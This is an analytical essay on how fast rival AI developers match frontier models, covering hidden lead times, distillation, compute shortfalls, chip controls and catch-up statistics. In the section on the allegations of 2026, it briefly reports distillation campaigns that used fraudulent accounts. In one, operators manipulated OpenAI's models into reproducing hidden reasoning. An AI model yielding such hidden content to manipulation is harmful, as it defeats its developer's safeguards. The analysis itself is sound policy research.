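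Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much the measured lag depends on the start date. By the time Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, it had passed Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. That was 4.9 months after Fable 5's release, 6.9 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 8.3 months after Anthropic's staff first had access to Mythos Preview. The two longer figures assume that Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5, as scaling01 estimated, and the longest also assumes that the version staff had in February was already that good. Moonshot had introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, so each figure includes at least 11 days when Moonshot had the model but hadn't released its weights.

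With the same change of start date, scaling01's forecast of how long a Chinese model will take to match Mythos Preview rises from 11 months to just over 12. scaling01 also thinks American laboratories test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese laboratories do, which could add about a month to the measured gap.

For GPT-5.5, the correction could change which company was first. AISI published GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones nine to ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got general access to Mythos Preview. If OpenAI already had an equally capable version more than ten weeks before AISI published, it reached that level before Anthropic's staff had that access.

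A hidden lead matters most for Bostrom's argument if the developer uses the unreleased model to build the next one faster. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not speed up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

### The recomputed intervals

The table gives a range for each case. The shorter figure is the public interval, which is correct if the rival's delay was as long as the leader's. The longer figure comes from correcting only the leader's date, assuming the rival had no delay.

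| Leader's result and internal date | Rival's result | Equal delays | No delay by the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, training finished in August 2022 | Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023 | 9 months | 16 months |
| GPT-4, training finished in August 2022 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 12 months | 19 months |
| GPT-4, training finished in August 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | 23.5 months |
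| o1's method, first success around October 2023 | R1-Lite-Preview, in mathematics only, November 2024 | 2.3 months | 13 months |
| Mythos Preview, staff access in February 2026 | GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, April or May 2026 | 3 to 4 weeks | 9 to 10 weeks |
| Mythos Preview, staff access in February 2026 | Open-weight models on The Last Ones | None shown after 8 months | None shown after 9 months |

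The true gaps could be even smaller than the shorter figures, because a follower can wait longer than the leader to disclose a model, as DeepMind did with Gopher. The internal dates also mark different stages of development: the end of training for GPT-4, the first wide use by staff for Mythos Preview, and an early research result for o1. The o1 row therefore has the widest range and is the weakest evidence of when OpenAI had a usable model.

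### Models held back in 2026

Scaling01 guessed in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. Firmer evidence of an unreleased model had appeared by the autumn. When OpenAI posted its mathematics manuscripts on 6 October, the unreleased model behind them had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the company must have had a working version for some time before then.

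OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI already had the shelved model in September, so if the two models were about equally capable, the November release date is at least a month too late as a measure of when OpenAI reached that level of ability.

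On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Such a pause could make the measured gap misleadingly small. If Anthropic releases nothing better while Chinese companies keep improving, those companies will eventually match its best public model, even if it has better unreleased models.

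Amodei's other measures limit how large a hidden lead could become. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

Cloutier and colleagues had already replied in August to the objection that safety testing makes American companies' leads look too short. They argue that long delays are not new, since OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4, while the public waited only 114 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. If delays have not grown, they cannot explain why open-weight models now seem to catch up faster.

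Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and these two delays were of different kinds. OpenAI spent much of GPT-4's delay turning a newly trained model into a usable product, whereas Anthropic's staff could already use Mythos Preview in February. The reply also predates Anthropic's pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. It is a good reason to doubt that delays alone made the intervals of early 2026 look short, but it provides little evidence about the months since.

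### What developers would have to disclose

To settle the matter, leaders and followers would have to give three dates for each important model: when its initial training ended, when staff first used it, and when the final version was ready. They would also have to give scores for the version that existed on each date, because a date alone does not show how capable the model was. They would have to include shelved models and systems they use only for their own research.

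Developers could supply much of this information later. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training, and an outside evaluator could run old snapshots from several companies on the same held-out test. Publishing the results a year late would reveal little about a company's current position but still show how long its lead had lasted.

Anthropic already publishes regular risk reports meant to cover all its models at the time, and these could include the dates and scores. The last report before it announced Mythos Preview discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. Chinese developers would have to disclose the same information, since their open weights show what a model can do but not when they finished training it.

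## Experiments and estimates on copying, distillation and compute

A developer can match a rival because it was already working on the same idea, as Google DeepMind was before the 2025 Olympiad. It can also rebuild the rival's system from a published method, as Meta did with GPT-3, or train its own model on answers from the rival's model, as the s1 team did with Gemini. Even an exact interval between the two results does not show which of these happened, but the difference matters for predicting the next interval. If the rival stops publishing methods and releasing models, a company with its own research programme can carry on, but one that relies on the rival's papers or its model's answers will slow down.

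### Three ways to offset a shortage of compute

Most followers have much less computing power than the leaders. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a follower could overcome a tenfold deficit by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Any of these would have to help followers much more than leaders, because the tenfold gap remains if both sides become twice as efficient.

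Epoch AI thinks innovation is more likely to favour the leaders, partly because testing ideas at scale takes compute, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a roughly twofold difference even after adjusting for purchasing power. Many of the most important innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute. But followers also innovate. DeepSeek developed GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, and a shortage of chips gives a company good reason to try risky ideas for saving compute.

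Copying a method avoids the work of discovering it, and can be very quick. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had rebuilt a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic did not release one until February 2025, five months after the announcement. If the rumour is true, working out the method took up only a small part of that time.

Copying quickly helps a company with little compute less than one might expect, because it still has to do a long training run while the leader moves on. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy a working recipe. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their methods and weights.

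DeepSeek-R1 looks like a counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for o1. If so, R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming with a tenth of the compute. But the o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in the later training. Reasoning was also an unusual case, because it raised efficiency much more than most innovations do, and R1 appeared while many companies were still learning how to use it.

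### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". If the teacher gives each possible next token k the probability p(k), and the student gives it q(k), training reduces

−Σ p(k) log q(k).

This sum over all possible tokens is smallest when the student's and teacher's probabilities are equal. The student therefore learns which token is most likely according to the teacher and also the probabilities the teacher assigns to the alternatives.

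A rival using a closed model through its developer's service doesn't get the full set of probabilities, only the text. It has to settle for reducing −log q(k*), where k* is the token the teacher actually wrote. This is the same as ordinary training on text, except that another model wrote the text. People now call this distillation too, and it usually goes as follows:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
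2. The teacher answers them, if possible writing out its reasoning.
3. The developer throws away wrong or badly written answers.
4. The student trains on the remaining answers, predicting them one token at a time.
5. The developer improves the student further with reinforcement learning.

Distillation is common and often uncontroversial. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts it as authorised when a company distils its own model or an open model whose licence permits this.

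### Distilling R1 into smaller models

DeepSeek carried out a well-known experiment with R1 as the teacher. It took the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's third training stage and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
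| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student reached 91% of R1's score on AIME, 97% on MATH and 87% on GPQA, with about a twentieth as many total parameters. The smallest reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Its GPQA score was not far above the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions.

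For a model of this size, distillation also worked much better than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported that the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 47% on AIME after reinforcement learning alone, about 26 points less than after training on R1's examples.

Epoch AI also compared the students with ordinary models and estimated that, without distillation, reaching the same scores would have taken several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA and at least 100 times as much on MATH. The saving was probably larger on MATH because it consists of school competition problems. A base model that already knows the mathematics can solve many more of these once it learns to work in steps and check the result, and R1's examples demonstrate both. GPQA also requires specialised scientific knowledge, which a model gets mostly from pretraining. R1's examples could add only a little knowledge because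 they came to about 4 billion tokens, while Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion.

MATH is also too easy to separate these models well. The 7-billion-parameter student was less than five points behind R1 on MATH but 24 points behind on AIME. A developer that reported only the MATH score could make a distilled model look nearly as good as the original.

There is less evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's small models may be another example. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on tests of factual recall. Epoch AI guesses from such cases that distillation makes a follower several times more efficient, but not ten times. It concludes that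 all three routes together probably do not offset a tenfold deficit. Epoch AI acknowledges that the data are patchy, and a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could overturn this conclusion.

A follower may never catch the leader and still be only months behind. Suppose that better chips, bigger budgets and better methods together multiply every developer's effective compute by ten each year, a round number chosen for illustration. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would then be 12 months behind. If distillation made it four times as efficient, it would have 40% of the leader's effective compute and be just under five months behind. Because both would keep growing at the same rate, that gap could last for years.

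### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distillation in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Anthropic then said on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Larger claims came later in the year.

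| Accuser | Accused | Scale claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, letter to lawmakers | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, 22 April to 5 June |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
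| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges |
| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot | 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts |

Lawfare gives the figures from the letter, and the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd gives the figures for Alibaba in September. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the counts should not be added together. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, more than 120 million of the exchanges took place after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That fits the reported peak of nearly 3 million.

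Anthropic described its evidence in February but did not publish the underlying records. It cited internet addresses, account metadata and reports from other companies, and said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Its account of the MiniMax campaign is the most detailed. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's launch. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it supports export controls on chips. It argued that Chinese progress depends significantly on American models and so does not show that the controls have failed.

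Records of this kind can show that a company collected answers, but not how much its model improved. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have more than a negligible effect. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, far more than the 20 billion in the worked examples used to train Olmo 3. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model, but warned that training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse.

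In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI says the campaign's operators manipulated its models into reproducing reasoning that it hides from users, without breaking its encryption. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports the scale of the campaign. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement.

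According to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, critics accused Moonshot of distilling Western models as soon as it released Kimi K3 in July. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Two weeks is very little time to collect data and train a model on it, so this campaign probably contributed little to Kimi K3. Moonshot's earlier use of Claude could have contributed more.

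Some Chinese researchers have openly described training on American models' answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. One of the papers came out in November 2024, two months before R1. In it, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and used them to build 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model.

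An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design had contributed too. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

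### Why distillation does not replace reinforcement learning

Lambert doubts that distillation explains Chinese progress, mainly because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Another model's answers contain that model's mistakes, so the student can't learn from them which of its own mistakes to stop making. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute, and a follower that collects answers from Claude still has to generate them.

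In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that distillation is used mainly at an earlier stage, to give a model its first examples of good reasoning. It is most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics. A long process of filtering, retraining and reinforcement learning follows, and distillation accounts for less of the model's final ability as that process contributes more. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that losing access to frontier models would not hamper Chinese laboratories much.

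Alibaba trained a small Qwen3 model by having it write its own answers and learn from a larger model's assessment of them. The small model scored 74.4% on AIME, compared with 55.0% when it imitated the larger model's answers, and the training needed a tenth as much compute as reinforcement learning. But Alibaba owned the larger model and could read its probabilities. A rival would have to pay for a frontier model to assess every attempt, which Lambert considers unaffordable. However, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers on a small scale.

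### Chip controls and blocked accounts in autumn 2026

In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil and the US government tightened its chip controls, which began a natural test of how much rivals depend on distillation and computing power. Since 19 November, data centres outside China have needed a licence to provide Chinese AI companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips.

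The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Constantin writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) that this would put the release of Kimi K4 at around mid-2027. Both articles rely on the same anonymous Reuters sources, so neither independently confirms the other.

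If Moonshot released a model every year instead of every six months, and each were as close to the frontier on release day as before, its average lag over a full cycle would rise by about three months rather than double. Other Chinese companies could also release something better in the meantime. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months, which would be longer than Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models since 2023 but within the range of four to 14 months.

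If the safeguards did delay GLM-5.5, distillation mattered more to Z.ai than Lambert's argument suggests. But Moonshot responded to the same safeguards by distilling models from Google and Meta instead. That supports another of Lambert's claims, that stopping distillation completely is almost impossible and restricting chip sales would have a much larger effect.

Chinese developers have also found ways to use less compute or different chips. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs like models with two to three trillion. Z.ai has also partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). LongCat soon became one of the three most used models on OpenRouter,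 an AI model marketplace. Popularity there depends on price as well as ability, so the ranking does not show that LongCat is near the frontier, but it does show that a company can train a competitive product without Nvidia's chips. Gul also argues that China has enough capable developers, dozens of them, to withstand the failure of one or two.

By early December, the restrictions had not clearly lengthened the measured lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, but Moonshot had finished it before the new chip rule took effect. The models the rule is most likely to delay are due in 2027. Epoch AI had already thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies were building enormous data centres while export controls held China back.

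### If the leaders stop releasing their best models

Followers have matched some results without access to the leader's model. Tencent never had a copy of AlphaGo, and DeepMind trained Gopher on web pages and books, not on GPT-3's answers. The intervals for Chinese language models in 2025 and 2026 are harder to interpret, because their developers could usually use the leaders' newest public models, if necessary through intermediaries. Those intervals may not predict future ones if the leaders keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic began to do in November when it paused general releases of new frontier models.

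Followers could still learn from older closed models, open-weight models and answers they had already collected. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories, since large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have their own valuable data. In the invented example above, losing the whole benefit of distillation would put a follower 12 months behind instead of just under five, so losing part of it would put the follower somewhere in between.

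The leader can use an unreleased model to write training data for its next one, and Lambert says frontier laboratories already do this. Withholding a model would therefore stop rivals from training on its outputs, while the leader still could. A lag of four to six months, measured while everyone could learn from the same public models, could then understate how far behind rivals would be.

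## Whether catch-up intervals are getting shorter

Rivals took about a year to match GPT-4 and about four months to match o1-preview, so leads in AI seem to be getting shorter. Much of the difference is due to GPT-4's unusually long lead. Several changes in the industry would also have shortened the intervals even if no company had become quicker at catching up.

### The case histories side by side

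The table lists the main cases by start date. The open column includes only systems built by rivals, so it leaves out DeepMind's own release of AlphaFold 2. The last column measures time from the leader's internal date, where outsiders know it. The higher figure in each range applies if the rival released its model without delay. Elapsed times run to 5 December 2026.

| Result | Public start date | First rival | First open rival | First rival, from the leader's internal date |
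|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 11 months (Fine Art) | 25.5 months (ELF OpenGo) | Unknown |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 7 months (Gopher, then secret) or 14.5 (Jurassic-1) | 25.5 months (BLOOM) | 14 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | 19 months (OpenFold) | 19 months (OpenFold) | Unknown |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 12 months (Claude 3 Opus) | 16 months (Llama 3.1 405B) | 12 to 19 months |
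| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | 6 months on developers' tests (Boltz-1), 24.5 on an outside test (ESMFold2) | The same | Unknown |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1 month (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 7.5 months (DeepSeek-V3) | Unknown |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 4.3 months (DeepSeek-R1) | 4.3 months (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.3 to 13 months, in mathematics only |
| Olympiad gold medal | July 2025 | 2 days (Google DeepMind) | 4 months (DeepSeekMath-V2) | Unknown |
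| IsoDDE | February 2026 | None known after 10 months | None known after 10 months | Unknown |
| Mythos Preview on a simulated network | April 2026 | 3 to 4 weeks (GPT-5.5) | None known after 8 months | 3 to 10 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | October 2026 | None known after 2 months | None known after 2 months | Unknown |

Rivals have clearly become faster at matching landmark language-model results. The first match took about a year for GPT-3 and GPT-4, and between two days and four months for the later results that rivals have matched. Protein prediction shows no such trend. Rivals took longer to match AlphaFold 3 than AlphaFold 2 on an outside test, and no known system has matched IsoDDE.

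The intervals in the open column fall from about two years to about four months by 2025, then stop falling. The internal dates cover only four cases, and the range for o1 is too wide to show a trend.

### Evidence that the intervals are shrinking

The best evidence that catch-up intervals are getting shorter comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who found that open-weight developers took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. They attribute this to a cycle in which one company makes an advance and the others work out what it did and reproduce it. Distillation makes this easier. scaling01 adds that catching up is easier than finding new capabilities because the leader has already shown which direction works.

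Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, also found that the gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. On programming alone, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost completely closed.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from trends in METR's time horizons that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, a lead of about 4.4 months of progress. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. However, the open-weight trend may depend on old results, because as of spring 2026 METR had tested no Chinese model released after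 November 2025.

Such extrapolations can be unreliable. In June 2026, Dborin extended a trend line on which the gap would reach zero on 3 December. That day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days, although on a different index from the same company. Dborin had not taken the forecast seriously, because the gap was not shrinking on most of the other benchmarks.

### Evidence that they are roughly constant

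Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found that the average gap stayed almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The gap narrowed sharply in programming but grew moderately on most other tests. A company or analyst who cares mainly about programming could therefore see rapid catching up even though the average barely changed.

Raschka's intervals, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, also show no steady decline. Epoch AI's averages, about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, do not show one either.

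With Epoch AI's scores, the interval can also be measured in the same way for every model that led its index. In the table, a leading model is matched when another company's model scores at least as high. The figures for groups are medians, calculated from scores up to mid-August 2026.

| Models that led the index | Points ahead of the best rival at release | Months until a rival caught up | Months until an open-weight model caught up |
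|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 16.5 | 11.6 | 16.3 |
| Five models, February to September 2024 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Nine models, December 2024 to February 2026 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 7.2 |

After GPT-4, the time until the first rival caught up did not shrink. It ranged from about two weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to seven months for o3. Measured by the same rule, the median was slightly longer for the later models, which counts against the claim that leads have kept getting shorter since 2024.

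Some of the intervals in this measurement depend on score differences of a fraction of a point, although most scores are uncertain by two points or more. The groups are also small.

### Evidence that they have grown since early 2025

The open-weight column offers some evidence that the gap has grown. Its median rose from about four months for the leaders of 2024 to about seven for later ones. However, Llama 3.1 405B alone closed three of the five gaps in the earlier group, so much of the difference comes from one unusually good release.

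The study of 17 benchmarks provides the strongest support, because it found that the gap had grown since DeepSeek-R1 on both public and mostly private tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that the gap on its index widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, though the change was well within the margin of error.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, AISI found that the gap on its own tests had narrowed, though the open-weight models it tested had not yet matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

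The three views are partly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The time it takes the first closed rival to catch up fell sharply after GPT-4 and has been roughly flat since 2024. Open-weight models have caught up fastest in programming, but they seem to have fallen somewhat further behind on unfamiliar tests since R1.

### More rivals

The first rival can arrive sooner simply because more companies are trying. Suppose that each of n rivals takes 24 months on average to match a result, that the times are independent, and that each rival has the same chance of succeeding in every month. The probability that one rival has not succeeded after t months is e^(−t/24). The probability that none of them has is

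(e^(−t/24))^n = e^(−nt/24),

so the first match arrives after an average of 24/n months.

| Rivals | Average for each rival | Average for the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 8 | 24 months | 3 months |

With eight rivals instead of two, the first match comes four times sooner, although no company has become any faster.

The number of serious rivals has grown a great deal. By Epoch AI's scores, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a model within eight points of the leader at the end of 2023. By mid-August 2026, eight companies did: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The leader went from one close rival to seven. Mistral fell outside the eight-point range in 2023 by less than a fifth of a point, but including it would raise the earlier count to only two rivals.

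In the simple model, increasing the number of rivals from one to seven would cut the catch-up interval by a factor of seven, more than enough to explain the fall from 12 months for GPT-4 to about three months for later models.

The model exaggerates the effect, though. Real rivals read the same papers, hire from each other and distil the same models, so they tend to succeed at about the same time rather than independently. The model also allows for a match on the first day, whereas companies need time to plan and train a model. If every rival needs at least six months and still takes 24 months on average, the first match takes an average of 6 + 18/n months, where n is the number of rivals. That is 15 months with two rivals and 8.25 months with eight, so the interval falls by less than half.

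The number of rivals still affects how an interval should be interpreted. The time to the first match measures how long a leader stays alone, which matters for Bostrom's argument about strategic advantage, but it is a poor guide to how long a typical competitor needs. Testing whether companies have become faster would require tracking the same companies across several results, including those they never matched.

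### Smaller steps

GPT-4 was also much further ahead when it came out. By Epoch AI's scores, it was 16.5 points above the best rival, Meta's LLaMA-65B, while the typical leader since then has been one to three points ahead. Rivals closed GPT-4's lead at about 1.4 points a month. Dividing the medians in the table gives about half a point a month for the leaders of 2024 and 0.7 for the later ones. On this rough measure, rivals since GPT-4 have had smaller gaps to close but have not closed them any faster.

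GPT-4's figure may be too high, because Epoch AI's table starts in 2023 and leaves out some of the best models of 2022. Google's PaLM 2, which came out two months after GPT-4, was 11.5 points behind it. Even if GPT-4 had led by only 11.5 points, rivals would have closed the gap by about a point a month, which is still faster than the later medians suggest.

The steps have become smaller partly because companies release models more often. More frequent releases by the rival also shorten the measured interval. If a rival improves steadily but releases a model once a year, outsiders see each improvement six months late on average. If it releases one every three months, they see it six weeks late. The switch to quarterly releases therefore shortens the measured interval by four and a half months, even though the rival's research is no faster.

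Comparing GPT-4 with all later models is also unfair, since people remember GPT-4 as a landmark partly because nobody matched it for a year. A fair comparison would use only the most outstanding later models. The closest equivalent on Epoch AI's index is o3, whose level no rival matched for seven months. That is shorter than GPT-4's 12 months, but the difference is much smaller than a comparison with GPT-4o would suggest.

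### Unmatched results

An average over matched results leaves out the ones that have gone unmatched longest. Of the four results since July 2025 in the table of cases, open-weight developers are known to have matched only the Olympiad result, which took them four months. If nobody has matched the other three, IsoDDE has gone unmatched for ten months so far, Mythos Preview for eight and OpenAI's manuscripts for two, so the average for all four will be at least six months and could be much longer.

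The same problem affects the newest leaders on Epoch AI's index. No open-weight model had equalled GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5 by mid-August, so the median of 7.2 months leaves them out. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by the time Moonshot published the Kimi model's weights in November. If it had also passed all three models on Epoch AI's index by then, their intervals would be at most about 8, 6.5 and 5 months respectively, and including them would barely change the median. Leaving them out has therefore probably not distorted the figure much.

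Choosing which followers to study can introduce a similar bias. scaling01 points out that Moonshot and Z.ai are the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories, and that they may look fast because their risky bets succeeded. An analyst who picks the fastest followers after the fact will find rapid catch-up even if most followers have fallen behind.

### Months and capability

A lead can also become shorter in months without becoming smaller in capability, if the leader's progress speeds up. The backward-looking gap is roughly

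months behind = 12 × (points behind) / (leader's points per year).

Catch-up intervals can shorten even when followers remain just as many points behind, if the frontier advances faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A follower eight points behind the best score would be about 12 months behind at the earlier rate and about six months behind at the later one.

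Followers would still have to improve twice as fast to stay eight points behind, so the shorter interval would reflect a real increase in their speed, though they would be no faster relative to the leader.

The capability gap can also grow if a follower stays four months behind while the frontier speeds up. In four months, the frontier gained less than three points at the earlier rate and gains five at the later one. Roughly constant intervals since 2023 therefore imply a wider capability gap.

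The evidence for the acceleration is fairly good, though its size and date are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. To estimate the acceleration, Epoch AI extended its own index back to December 2021, but it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also reports a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons, of 40% in October 2024.

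In a later analysis with data from September 2026, Epoch AI separated reasoning models from the rest and left out everything before 2023. It found that non-reasoning models improved by six points a year and reasoning models by 14. At these rates, closing an eight-point gap would have taken 16 months before and would take about seven now. The trend line for reasoning models also started almost five points above the other when OpenAI released o1-preview, so the frontier both jumped and began rising faster.

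### AI-assisted research

If AI now speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could matter more than it used to. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for such an effect, reviewing internal data on models, computing and staff and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That earlier period already included most of the acceleration on Epoch AI's index. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

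*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's estimate of the acceleration itself ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other laboratories. Part of Anthropic's gain may therefore have come from catching up with its competitors. Epoch AI's trend for the whole frontier was still a straight line up to June 2026, so any doubling was not yet clear in public models.

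Bostrom argued that the value of a lead depends on how much AI improves during it. A leader improving by 14 points a year gains 4.7 points in four months. If it doubled its pace, it would gain 9.3 points in that time, and a follower still improving at the old rate would need eight months to gain as much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. On that timeline, a four-month lead would be a third of the remaining time.

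One counterargument is that followers get the same tools. They can pay to use the leaders' public models, and open-weight models are becoming good enough to help with research. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing fast code for graphics chips, and such code makes experiments quicker and cheaper to run. Faster research would also help followers invent their own methods, which Epoch AI considers the only one of their three routes that could take them past the leaders. Knowledge of how to use the tools can spread too. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found most informative, and said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

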